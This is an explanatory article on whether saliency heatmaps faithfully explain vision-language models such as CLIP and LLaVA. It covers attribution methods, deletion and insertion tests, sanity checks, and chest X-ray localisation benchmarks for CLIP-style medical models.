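# Do saliency heatmaps faithfully explain vision-language models?

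## What a heatmap of a vision-language model claims, and how the claim is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a text and returns either a score for how well they match or an answer in words. People use VLMs to search photo libraries, describe scenes for blind users and draft answers about medical scans. To see which part of the image an answer came from, they usually use a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which overlays the image with red where a region counted for much and blue where it counted for little. The colours come from an attribution method, which gives each part of the input, whether pixel, patch or word, a number for its importance to the output.

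A heatmap is a claim about cause and effect. Red on a dog's head means that the answer "dog" depended on the head, so the model would have given "dog" a lower probability if the head had been covered. This can be false even if the red is exactly where a person would have put it. Researchers designed most current heatmap methods for image classifiers, which take one image and pick from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models differ from classifiers in ways that matter for heatmaps.

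### Two kinds of model

OpenAI's CLIP is the template for models that return a score. It has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training raises the cosine similarity of the two vectors for each true pair in a batch and lowers it for every other combination of image and text.

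To sort a photo into categories, a user writes one caption per category ("A photo of a dog.") and the model computes the similarity $s_k$ between the photo and each caption $k$. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that cap, similarities of 0.27 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat" become probabilities of 95% and 5%. Anyone who draws a heatmap has to choose whether to explain the similarity or the probability. The similarity depends only on the photo and one caption, but the probability also depends on the other captions, so the probability map for "dog" against "cat" may differ from the one for "dog" against "car" on the same photo.

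Nearly all of these networks are transformers. A transformer represents its input as tokens, which are vectors that each stand for a piece of a word or a square patch of the image. Its attention layers mix these tokens. Each token gets a row of positive weights over the tokens in the sequence, which add up to one, and its new vector is the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. The table of weights is $A = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})$, where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are two linear transformations of the token vectors and $d$ is the dimension of each row. A layer does this several times in parallel, and each copy is called a "head".

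Generative VLMs put an image through the same machinery as a sentence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA, an open model whose plan many later ones follow. In the version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes apart, the software crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches, a grid of 24 by 24. CLIP's image encoder turns each patch into a vector. An adapter then converts these vectors to the format of the language model's word vectors; Liu and colleagues used a single matrix for this, while the design in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, has a small neural network in that place. The 576 visual tokens go in front of the tokens of the question, and the language model processes the whole row as one sequence. It then writes the answer $x_1, \dots, x_L$ one token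 at a time, with probability

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Every new word depends on the image, on the question and on the words already written.

### Ways to draw the map

The most direct way to test whether a region matters is to cover it. Occlusion slides a blank square over the image, runs the model again at each position and records the drop in the output, $f(I) - f(I \text{ without region } R)$. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it is slow. Moving a 10-by-10 window in steps of 10 over an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 500 runs. Because occlusion covers one place at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice.

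RISE covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by $N$ random masks $M_i$, each of which hides a different part of it, and score a pixel $\lambda$ by how well the model did when that pixel was visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

The output $f$ can be the probability of a label or of the next word in a caption, so the method applies unchanged to generative VLMs.

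Gradient methods compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel instead of covering parts of the image. This gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for all pixels. But because networks saturate, the gradient can be zero even for an input that determines the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 entirely because of the input.

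Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, typically a black image, to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, each set fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The baseline is also a choice. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets a score of zero however the model uses it. This is a drawback for chest X-rays, where air is dark.

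Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar of all these methods, works with the network's internal features instead of its pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer (each a coarse grid that shows where in the image some pattern occurs), average the gradient of the chosen output $y^c$ over each grid of $Z$ cells, and use the averages as weights:

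$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In the Grad-CAM paper's example, a photo of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog. An older gradient method gave almost the same map for both. The output $y^c$ can be a class, a word in a caption or an answer to a question. But a transformer has no convolutional layer, so users have to choose what to use in place of $A^k$, and "Grad-CAM" on a VLM can mean several different computations.

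Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, hands the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP maps, so the map partly reflects the network's implementation.

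Transformers suggest a cheaper route, since they compute a table of weights between tokens anyway. Raw attention takes the weights of the last layer and paints them on the patches. But by the last layer each token is already a mixture of many others, so a high weight on a patch's token no longer means a high weight on that patch. Attention rollout, from Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema (2020), traces the mixing back by multiplying the layers together,

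$$R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}, \qquad \hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12\,(A^{(l)} + \mathbb{I}),$$

where $A^{(l)}$ averages the heads of layer $l$ and the identity matrix $\mathbb{I}$ accounts for the connection that carries each token past the layer unchanged. Nothing in this product refers to the answer. For a given input, rollout gives one map, whichever output the user asks about.

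Gradient-weighted attention brings the output back in. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, drop the negative products and average over the heads $h$:

$$\bar A = \mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

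$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs once per layer. The heatmap is the row of $R$ for the token from which the model takes its output. Models with separate attention between image and text need extra rules of the same kind.

All of these methods except occlusion and RISE need gradients, activations or attention weights. Companies do not release those for their closed commercial models, so most research on the question uses open models.

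### Faithful, plausible, or merely in the right place

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it matches what a person expects to see marked. Petsiuk and colleagues use a photo of a car on a road to show how a heatmap can be faithful without being plausible. If the classifier outputs "car" partly because of the road, a faithful map marks the road, and a test that compares the map with a box around the car gives it a lower score for doing so.

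Localisation is narrower than plausibility, because it only measures whether the map lands on an annotated object. There are two standard measures. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the annotated region, and the result is hits divided by hits plus misses. Intersection over union (IoU) cuts the map off at a threshold, then divides the area that the map and the annotation share by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the threshold. Researchers often use localisation as a substitute for plausibility, although the two can differ, since a person asked why a picture shows "cooking" might well mark the stove. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collected eight datasets for testing maps of image classifiers, and three of them use the outline of the object as the human explanation.

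Nobody knows in advance what a network uses, so a heatmap's faithfulness can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers commonly change the image according to the map instead and measure how the model responds. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the model's confidence against the share of pixels removed. The area under that curve is the deletion score, and lower is better because confidence should drop quickly when the pixels that matter are removed. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, and a higher area under its curve is better.

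A heatmap can look right and still be unfaithful to the model, as a simple example can show. Suppose a picture is divided into four cells, with a cow at the top left, sky at the top right, grass at the bottom left and a fence at the bottom right. Suppose also that the model learned from photos of cows in meadows, and that its confidence in "cow" starts at 0.05, rises by 0.15 if the cow is visible and rises by 0.70 if the grass is visible. With the whole picture visible, its confidence is 0.90.

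| Cell | True effect on confidence | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Grass | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Fence | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Map A's peak is on the cow, so it passes the pointing game, and with a cut-off at half the maximum, its IoU with the cow's cell is 1. Map B, which is exactly what occlusion would produce here, misses the cow and has an IoU of 0.

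Deleting cells in map A's order removes the cow, then the fence, the sky and the grass, and the model's confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.05. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.68. Map B's order removes the grass first, and the confidence goes from 0.90 to 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, for an area of 0.19. Deleting cells in random order would give an average area of 0.475, so map A, which any viewer would prefer, does worse than chance. The insertion test also favors map B, with an area of 0.76 against 0.27 for map A.

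Unlike in the toy example, there is no neutral way to remove a pixel from a real image. Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon", so they insert pixels into a blurred image but replace deleted pixels with a constant colour. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general concern: confidence may fall only because the network was never trained on images altered this way. They report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between the side effects of editing, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method.

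Deletion and insertion also favour different kinds of map, so a claim that some method is "the most faithful" means little without the name of the test. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps, which pick out the crucial spot first, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring in useful surroundings. This difference helps to reconcile two seemingly conflicting results for Grad-CAM on vision transformers. Chefer and colleagues removed image tokens in order of importance and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Gradient-weighted attention scored 17.3, rollout 20.1, raw attention 24.0 and Grad-CAM 34.1. Yet Grad-CAM came first overall on vision transformers in a later comparison of 11 methods, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues. It had the best insertion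 score, 0.525, but a rather poor deletion score, 0.138 against 0.068 for a variant of integrated gradients. The two studies also compared Grad-CAM with different methods, since the benchmark included no attention maps.

### Earlier disputes over maps

Before VLMs became common, researchers had already found reasons to distrust a saliency map that looks good. In the best-known work, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map that explains a model should change when the model does. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, from the output layer downwards, until no learned weights remained, and compared the maps at each stage. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

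Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that was popular for its crisp pictures, hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised. Neither did those from its combination with Grad-CAM. Both sets of heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but by structural similarity, a standard index of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible through several rounds of randomisation because the formula multiplies by the input image, but the signs of the scores scrambled almost immediately.

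Three years later Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the verdict on guided backpropagation depended heavily on the choice of images. If an image contains one digit on a black background, a correct map from a trained network will mark the digit, but a map from a random network may mark it too, so the similarity between the maps is not evidence for or against the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map for the trained network had to differ from the random network's map. One task used pairs of photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always taken from one fixed group of objects. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso on the trained network but both photos on the random one, so it passed this test, as did plain gradients.

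Their evidence is mostly sample maps for the reader to inspect, and the 2018 paper warned against relying on such inspection. The logical point still holds. Sensitivity to the weights is a minimum requirement, and a method can meet it and still mark the wrong region.

The debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions dates from 2019 and concerned only text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers agreed only weakly with gradient-based importance, and that they could often substitute very different weights without changing the prediction much. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected that the substitute weights came from a separate search for each input, not from a trained model. They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, and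 found that the weights from those models were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler network. Together, the papers support the conclusion that attention weights carry some information about the computation, but that how much they reveal about a given answer must be tested case by case. Both papers used small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, whereas a vision-language model can have dozens of layers and 576 image tokens in the sequence.

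### What changes when text enters

Much of the evidence on CLIP heatmaps comes from tests that leave out the text. Kowsar and colleagues compared heatmap methods on three networks, using 5,000 everyday photos and ten sets of medical images. Occlusion ranked first overall on CLIP and Grad-CAM ranked first on a standard vision transformer, although both networks use the same image architecture. This is a good reason to retest a method before using it on another model. But Kowsar and colleagues discarded CLIP's text encoder and explained the image encoder alone, as a classifier. Their ranking therefore applies to an image network with CLIP's training, and doesn't show how well any map explains a match between a photo and a sentence.

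With the text back in, the model can also get the answer from the text. Chefer and colleagues tested two older VLMs on 10,000 questions about images, removing image tokens in one test and text tokens in another. Accuracy did not fall to zero in either test, even with every token of one kind gone, because the remaining input was often enough for a reasonable guess. For example, a model can answer "yellow" to a question about the colour of a banana without any picture. A model's language prior is what it would answer from the text alone. Where this prior is strong, a deletion curve over the image stays high whether the map is good or bad. When the image and the text are each enough to give the answer, the test can also fail in a stricter sense that can be proved.

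When the answer instead needs both inputs, attribution formulas can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. Another method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective. If $x_1$ is the evidence in the image and $x_2$ is the evidence in the question, the choice of formula determines whether the image gets all of the credit or half of it.

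A classifier produces one score and so needs one map, but a generative VLM makes a prediction for every token, and each prediction has its own map. If the model writes "The bus on the left is red", the map for "red" may be informative, but the map for "is" can hardly be, because grammar supplies that word. Even "bus" may depend little on the image if the question already mentioned a bus. To get a single heatmap for the sentence, one has to pick a word or combine the maps, for instance by explaining the logarithm of the answer's probability, which is a sum over tokens. Deletion tests require a similar choice, because the model may write a different sentence when part of the image is removed. The tester can either hold the original answer fixed and track its probability, or compare the two texts. A map can also mark the wrong object, as when the map for "dog" highlights the cat, a fault known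 as semantic misalignment.

Finally, in a LLaVA-style model, the attention weights from the position that predicts the next word add up to one over image and text tokens together. Suppose 3% of the weight falls on the 576 image patches and 97% on the text. A program that keeps only the image weights and rescales them to fill the colour range will draw a heatmap as vivid as if the image had received 90%. Information from the image can also reach the prediction indirectly. The question tokens come after the visual tokens and take up information from them in the early layers, so a late layer can draw on the image through the word "bus" while putting almost no weight on any patch. Raw attention omits this route. Rollout and gradient-weighted attention include it, but a map restricted to the patches still shows only how the image's share is divided among them, not how large that share is.

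## Heatmaps from CLIP-style models on chest X-rays

Radiologists can outline the part of a chest X-ray that supports a diagnosis, and researchers can compare a heatmap with that outline. This comparison measures localisation, so a good score is at best indirect evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Most of the evidence on CLIP-style models in this field is of this kind, and the method comes from an older benchmark for ordinary classifiers.

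### Seven methods against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven attribution methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion) on convolutional networks that detect ten findings. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The first set of outlines was the reference, and the second set's score against it was the human baseline for the maps. Later studies use these outlines under the name CheXlocalize.

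Saporta and colleagues scored each map by IoU and by hit rate, also called the pointing game. They counted only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed findings did not lower the scores.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, did best overall, but in the July 2022 version of the paper its IoU was on average 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate, and it generally grew as findings got smaller and their shapes more complex. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% above the radiologists', presumably because radiologists disagree with one another about where such a hazy patch ends.

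The most puzzling result is for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes. The network recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the peak of the heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. AUROC is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the network may rely on something next to the device. Saporta and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know whether the model or the heatmap method causes poor localisation.

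The gap remains in late 2026. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) scored Grad-CAM maps from two newly trained classifiers on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. The map's peak was inside the finding's outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The transformer's result matters here because many CLIP-style models use the same kind of image encoder. Part of its lower score may come from Grad-CAM, since two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, agreed with each other on the transformer far better than either agreed with Grad-CAM.

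### MedCLIP and the missing text

Unlike those networks, MedCLIP takes both images and text as input. Zifeng Wang and colleagues introduced this CLIP-style model in 2022 for chest X-rays and the language of radiology reports. Its two encoders turn an X-ray and a phrase into vectors of 512 numbers each, and the match score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors times a learned constant.

*Envisioning MedCLIP* (Hashmi, Mahapatra and Yaqub, 2024) applied four conventional methods to MedCLIP: gradient backpropagation, occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-Shapley, which combines gradients with a rule from game theory for dividing credit. The study used 2,000 random X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital. The maps for different diseases came out almost alike. All four methods marked a large part of the image as important, often including pixels outside the patient's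 body. If the maps for an enlarged heart and a collapsed lung look the same, they can't help a doctor see why the model preferred one diagnosis to the other.

Their remedy brings the text in at the end. First, they run an attribution method on the image encoder alone, once for each of the 512 numbers in the image vector. This gives 512 maps $F^i$, each showing which pixels affect number $i$. Then they encode the phrase as a vector $T$ and use its entries as weights:

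$$F^{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{512} T_i\, F^i$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, the first sensitive to the outline of the heart and the second to the base of the lungs. A phrase with the vector (0.9, 0.1) would produce a map that mostly highlights the heart. The 512 maps are slow to compute, but they can be reused for every phrase, because a new phrase requires only a new weighted sum.

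The remedy differs less from the conventional methods than it appears to. If we ignore that cosine similarity scales both vectors to length one, the match score is proportional to $\sum_i T_i I_i$, where $I_i$ is the $i$-th number of the image vector. Its gradient with respect to a pixel $x$ is $\sum_i T_i\, \partial I_i/\partial x$, which is the same weighted sum. Occlusion and integrated gradients add up in the same way. Applying these methods directly to the match score should therefore produce the remedy's map, apart from the effect of the scaling. The difference between the bad and good maps must then come from the scaling, from the output that the conventional maps explained, or from the way the software displayed the scores. Hashmi and colleagues did not test which of these was responsible.

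The evidence for the improvement is also early and almost entirely visual. It consists of two figures with sample maps. In the second figure, the highlighted areas are smaller and move when the phrase changes. Hashmi and colleagues judge that these areas fit clinical practice, but they report no IoU, hit rate, deletion score or radiologist ratings.

They also count every mark outside the body as a false positive, which assumes that MedCLIP ignores those pixels. That assumption may be wrong, because the margin of an X-ray often contains letters and markers. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) note that images from one make of scanner in PadChest, a Spanish collection, have an "R" in the corner that could act as a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't medical evidence for it. If MedCLIP used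 such a letter, a faithful map would mark it.

### Seven CLIP-style models, scored

*XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports the quantitative results that the MedCLIP study lacks. It compares seven CLIP-style models on seven X-ray datasets, with 36 findings and 12,601 cases in total. One model is OpenAI's original CLIP, and another, BiomedCLIP, was trained on images and text from scientific articles. The other five (MedKLIP, KAD, MAVL, DeViDe and CARZero) were trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports.

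Luo and colleagues drew two kinds of map. One kind, the similarity map, compares the vector of the phrase with the vector of each image patch, instead of with the vector of the whole image, and colours each patch by the result. CLIP and BiomedCLIP allow only this kind because their image and text encoders don't exchange information before the final score. CLIP's training compares captions only with whole images, so its patch vectors aren't directly trained to match words. A poor similarity map may therefore be weak evidence about how the model reached its score.

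The second kind uses cross-attention, in which tokens of one input take a weighted average over tokens of the other. *CARZero* (Lai, Yao and colleagues, 2024) builds this step into the match score. Its model encodes a sentence such as "There is cardiomegaly." (an enlarged heart) as a single vector. In the attention formula, this vector supplies the only row of $Q$ and the patches of the X-ray supply $K$, so each patch gets one weight. The model averages the patches with these weights, and further layers turn the result into the score. The heatmap shows the weights, enlarged to the size of the X-ray. *MedKLIP* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a description of the disease instead of the sentence and averages the attention maps of several layers.

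These maps depend on the text, unlike attention rollout on an image encoder. But they are still raw attention over patch vectors that already mix information from the whole image. A large weight also doesn't show whether the patch raised or lowered the disease score, which depends on the patch's content and the later layers.

Luo and colleagues scored the maps with the pointing game, IoU and Dice, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. For IoU and Dice, they tried every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and reported the best score. Choosing the best cut-off requires the regions radiologists marked, which a hospital doesn't have for a new patient, so these scores overstate how well the maps would do in practice. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, Dice was 11.8 percentage points lower for DeViDe and 5.9 points lower for CARZero.

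CARZero won the pointing game on all seven collections. On CheXlocalize it averaged 33.4% over 13 findings, against 27.0% for DeViDe in second place and 3.2% for CLIP. The averages hide large differences between findings, and between collections for the same finding:

| Hit rate of CARZero's maps (%) | CheXlocalize | ChestX-ray14 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 86.6 | 99.3 | 76.3 |
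| Fluid around the lung | 23.1 | 60.1 | 15.2 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 14.4 | 50.6 | 41.6 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 18.2 | 42.9 | 33.3 |
| Nodule, mass or other lesion | 42.9 | 24.1 (nodules only) | 37.6 |

An enlarged heart may be too easy a test, because the heart is big and sits in about the same place on every X-ray. A fixed picture with a red spot over the heart would score well without any information about the patient, and Luo and colleagues report no such baseline. Heatmaps were much less accurate for small findings. On a fourth collection, CheXDet-10, CARZero's peak landed on 20.3% of fractures and 14.3% of calcifications. Diffuse disease could even reverse the models' ranking. For interstitial lung disease, which spreads through the lung tissue, CARZero hit 2.1% of cases in VinDr-CXR and MedKLIP hit 40.6%.

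Some of the variation must come from the annotations. CheXlocalize has outlines, while the other two collections in the table have boxes, and a box around a thin, slanting streak is much easier to hit than the streak itself. Some also comes from small samples. The 18.2% for pneumothorax on CheXlocalize is consistent with two hits in eleven cases. On VinDr-CXR, CARZero scored 100% on collarbone fractures and the other six models scored 0%, which suggests that only one X-ray in the test set showed such a fracture.

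Across the seven models, the ones that classified diseases better also located them better, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Luo and colleagues conclude that models that classify well often localise well too, but seven models are limited evidence for this. The five models trained on X-rays are also the five with cross-attention, so their heatmaps are of a different kind from those of CLIP and BiomedCLIP, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better heatmap method. The link is also weaker within a single model. Luo and colleagues note that the models classify pneumothorax, calcification and nodules well, yet their heatmaps highlight the wrong place, much as those of Saporta's networks did for support devices.

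### Hits, misses and shortcuts

Pneumothorax shows why a miss is hard to interpret. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays with a pneumothorax also show a drain, which a network can use to make the diagnosis. Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a DenseNet-121 had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, and another study in which six CLIP-based models also did better when a drain was present. A model that relies on the drain is like one that relies on the grass in the cow example. A faithful map of such a model marks the drain, which counts as a miss if the drain lies outside the outlined air pocket. A map that marks the air pocket instead counts as a hit, but the doctor cannot tell from it that the model used the drain.

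The evidence on MedCLIP itself is thinner. Pedersen and colleagues froze a version of its image encoder and trained small classifiers on the output of 17 successive stages. The last classifier detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.840 when drains were present and 0.812 when they were absent, a small gap. The classifiers' confidence rose late in the network, where earlier work had found that localized shortcuts tend to appear. But the drain labels were poor. Three of the five images the team inspected closely had a visible drain but were labeled "no drain".

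Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Mask of Truth* by hiding the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays. Every convolutional network they had trained on PadChest still classified better than chance. So the X-rays contain usable information outside the region a radiologist would mark, and at least some networks use it. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) and *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) examine which regions drive the answers of generative medical models.

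A heatmap that matches radiologists' annotations can also mislead, because the method may have that agreement built in. In *MATEX*, Imran, Lee and Lee (2026) explain CLIP's scores for X-rays with a map that adds up gradients and attention. Their software also searches the report for phrases such as "left lower lung" and multiplies one of the map's four terms by up to 3.5 in the matching part of the image. They say this moves the map towards the right place when the model's own attribution highlights an unrelated area. In those cases, the map hides the fact that the model relied on a different area. The map's overlap with expert annotations therefore partly measures how well the software parsed the report.

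Plausible maps could still be useful to doctors if they accompanied correct answers more often than implausible maps did. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether correct positive findings had maps more concentrated on the chest than false alarms did, a much looser standard than matching a radiologist's outline. They used their two classifiers, trained on X-rays from one American hospital. At that hospital, map concentration barely separated correct findings from false alarms, with AUROCs of 0.484 and 0.524, where 0.5 is chance. The models' confidence separated them better, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.660. On X-rays from Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced that to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%.

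## When the heatmap marks the wrong concept: measuring semantic misalignment

Suppose a photo shows a dog on the left and a cat on the right, and the heatmap for "dog" is red on the cat. The map is semantically misaligned because it conflicts with what the word refers to in the picture. It may still be faithful, since the model may have relied on the cat when it processed "dog". A map that marks the dog can also be unfaithful if the model relied on something else.

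Suppose a model gives this photo and the caption "dog" a similarity score of 0.27, and a tester then covers one animal at a time. Covering the dog should lower the score more if the model distinguishes the two animals, but covering the cat may lower it more if the model confuses them.

| Model | Drop from covering the dog | Drop from covering the cat | Map marks | IoU with the dog | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
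| Confused | 0.01 | 0.06 | Cat | 0 | Yes |
| Sound | 0.06 | 0.01 | Cat | 0 | No |
| Confused | 0.01 | 0.06 | Dog | 1 | No |

In the first row, the red on the cat accurately shows the model's error, so the developer should fix the model. In the second row, the model is fine and the developer needs a different heatmap method. The IoU is 0 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to decide which to change. The third row is probably the most dangerous for a user, because the map looks perfect despite the confusion.

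Covering the animals gives a clear answer here only because they stand apart and the tester knew to try the cat. In most photos, it is less obvious what to cover. Small changes to an image can also move a CLIP heatmap to irrelevant regions without changing the prediction, according to *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (ICML 2026).

### How one word's map leaks into another's

Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, studied heatmaps for things that are not in the image. In one example, standard methods applied to a photo of a horse and a dog still produce a map for "sheep" with red on the animals. They call this explanation hallucination, and define it as occurring when the map for an absent class has an average value at least as high as the map for the class in the image.

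Bilgiç and colleagues begin their explanation of the misalignment with the text encoder. CLIP represents each word as a vector of length one, and two words have a cosine similarity of zero only if their vectors are at right angles. They computed this similarity for all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 class names in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The lowest value was 0.10 and the mean was 0.59. Words with related meanings have similar vectors, but a mean this high shows that the vectors of unrelated words overlap a good deal too.

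The vector for "sheep" therefore splits into a part along "dog" and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$a_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; a_{\text{dog}} + a_{\perp}$$

If a heatmap method is linear in the text vector, meaning that the map for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their maps, then the map $V$ splits in the same way:

$$V_{\text{sheep}} = \cos\theta\; V_{\text{dog}} + V_{\perp}$$

Bilgiç and colleagues call the first term the ghost signal. Suppose the cosine is 0.6 and the map for "dog" has a value of 1.0 on the dog and 0.1 on the grass. The ghost signal in the map for "sheep" is then 0.6 on the dog and 0.06 on the grass. If the remainder is small and the software stretches every map to the full colour range, the two maps look the same.

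This derivation is exact only for simple methods. The maps of gradient-weighted attention, for instance, are not linear in the text vector, so Bilgiç and colleagues rely on an approximation there. They also correlated overlap, measured as the cosine similarity of the two words, with the total value of the map for the absent word. The coefficients ranged from 0.18 for gradient-weighted attention to 0.35 for Grad-CAM, which means overlap explains only 3% to 12% of the variation in that total. The correlation is statistically reliable, but it hardly supports their description of overlap as a primary cause.

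Their remedy, orthogonal semantic projection (OSP), removes the overlap from the text vector before the heatmap method runs. It needs a list of distractors, which are words whose share of the vector should go. The procedure picks the distractor that overlaps most with the target vector $a$ and removes its share, then picks the one that overlaps most with what is left, and so on. If the columns of the matrix $D$ are the vectors of the chosen distractors, the remainder is

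$$r = a - D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top a,$$

which the software rescales to length one and uses in place of $a$. The vector $r$ is at right angles to every chosen distractor. With "dog" as the only distractor for "sheep", $r$ points along $a_\perp$ and the ghost signal disappears.

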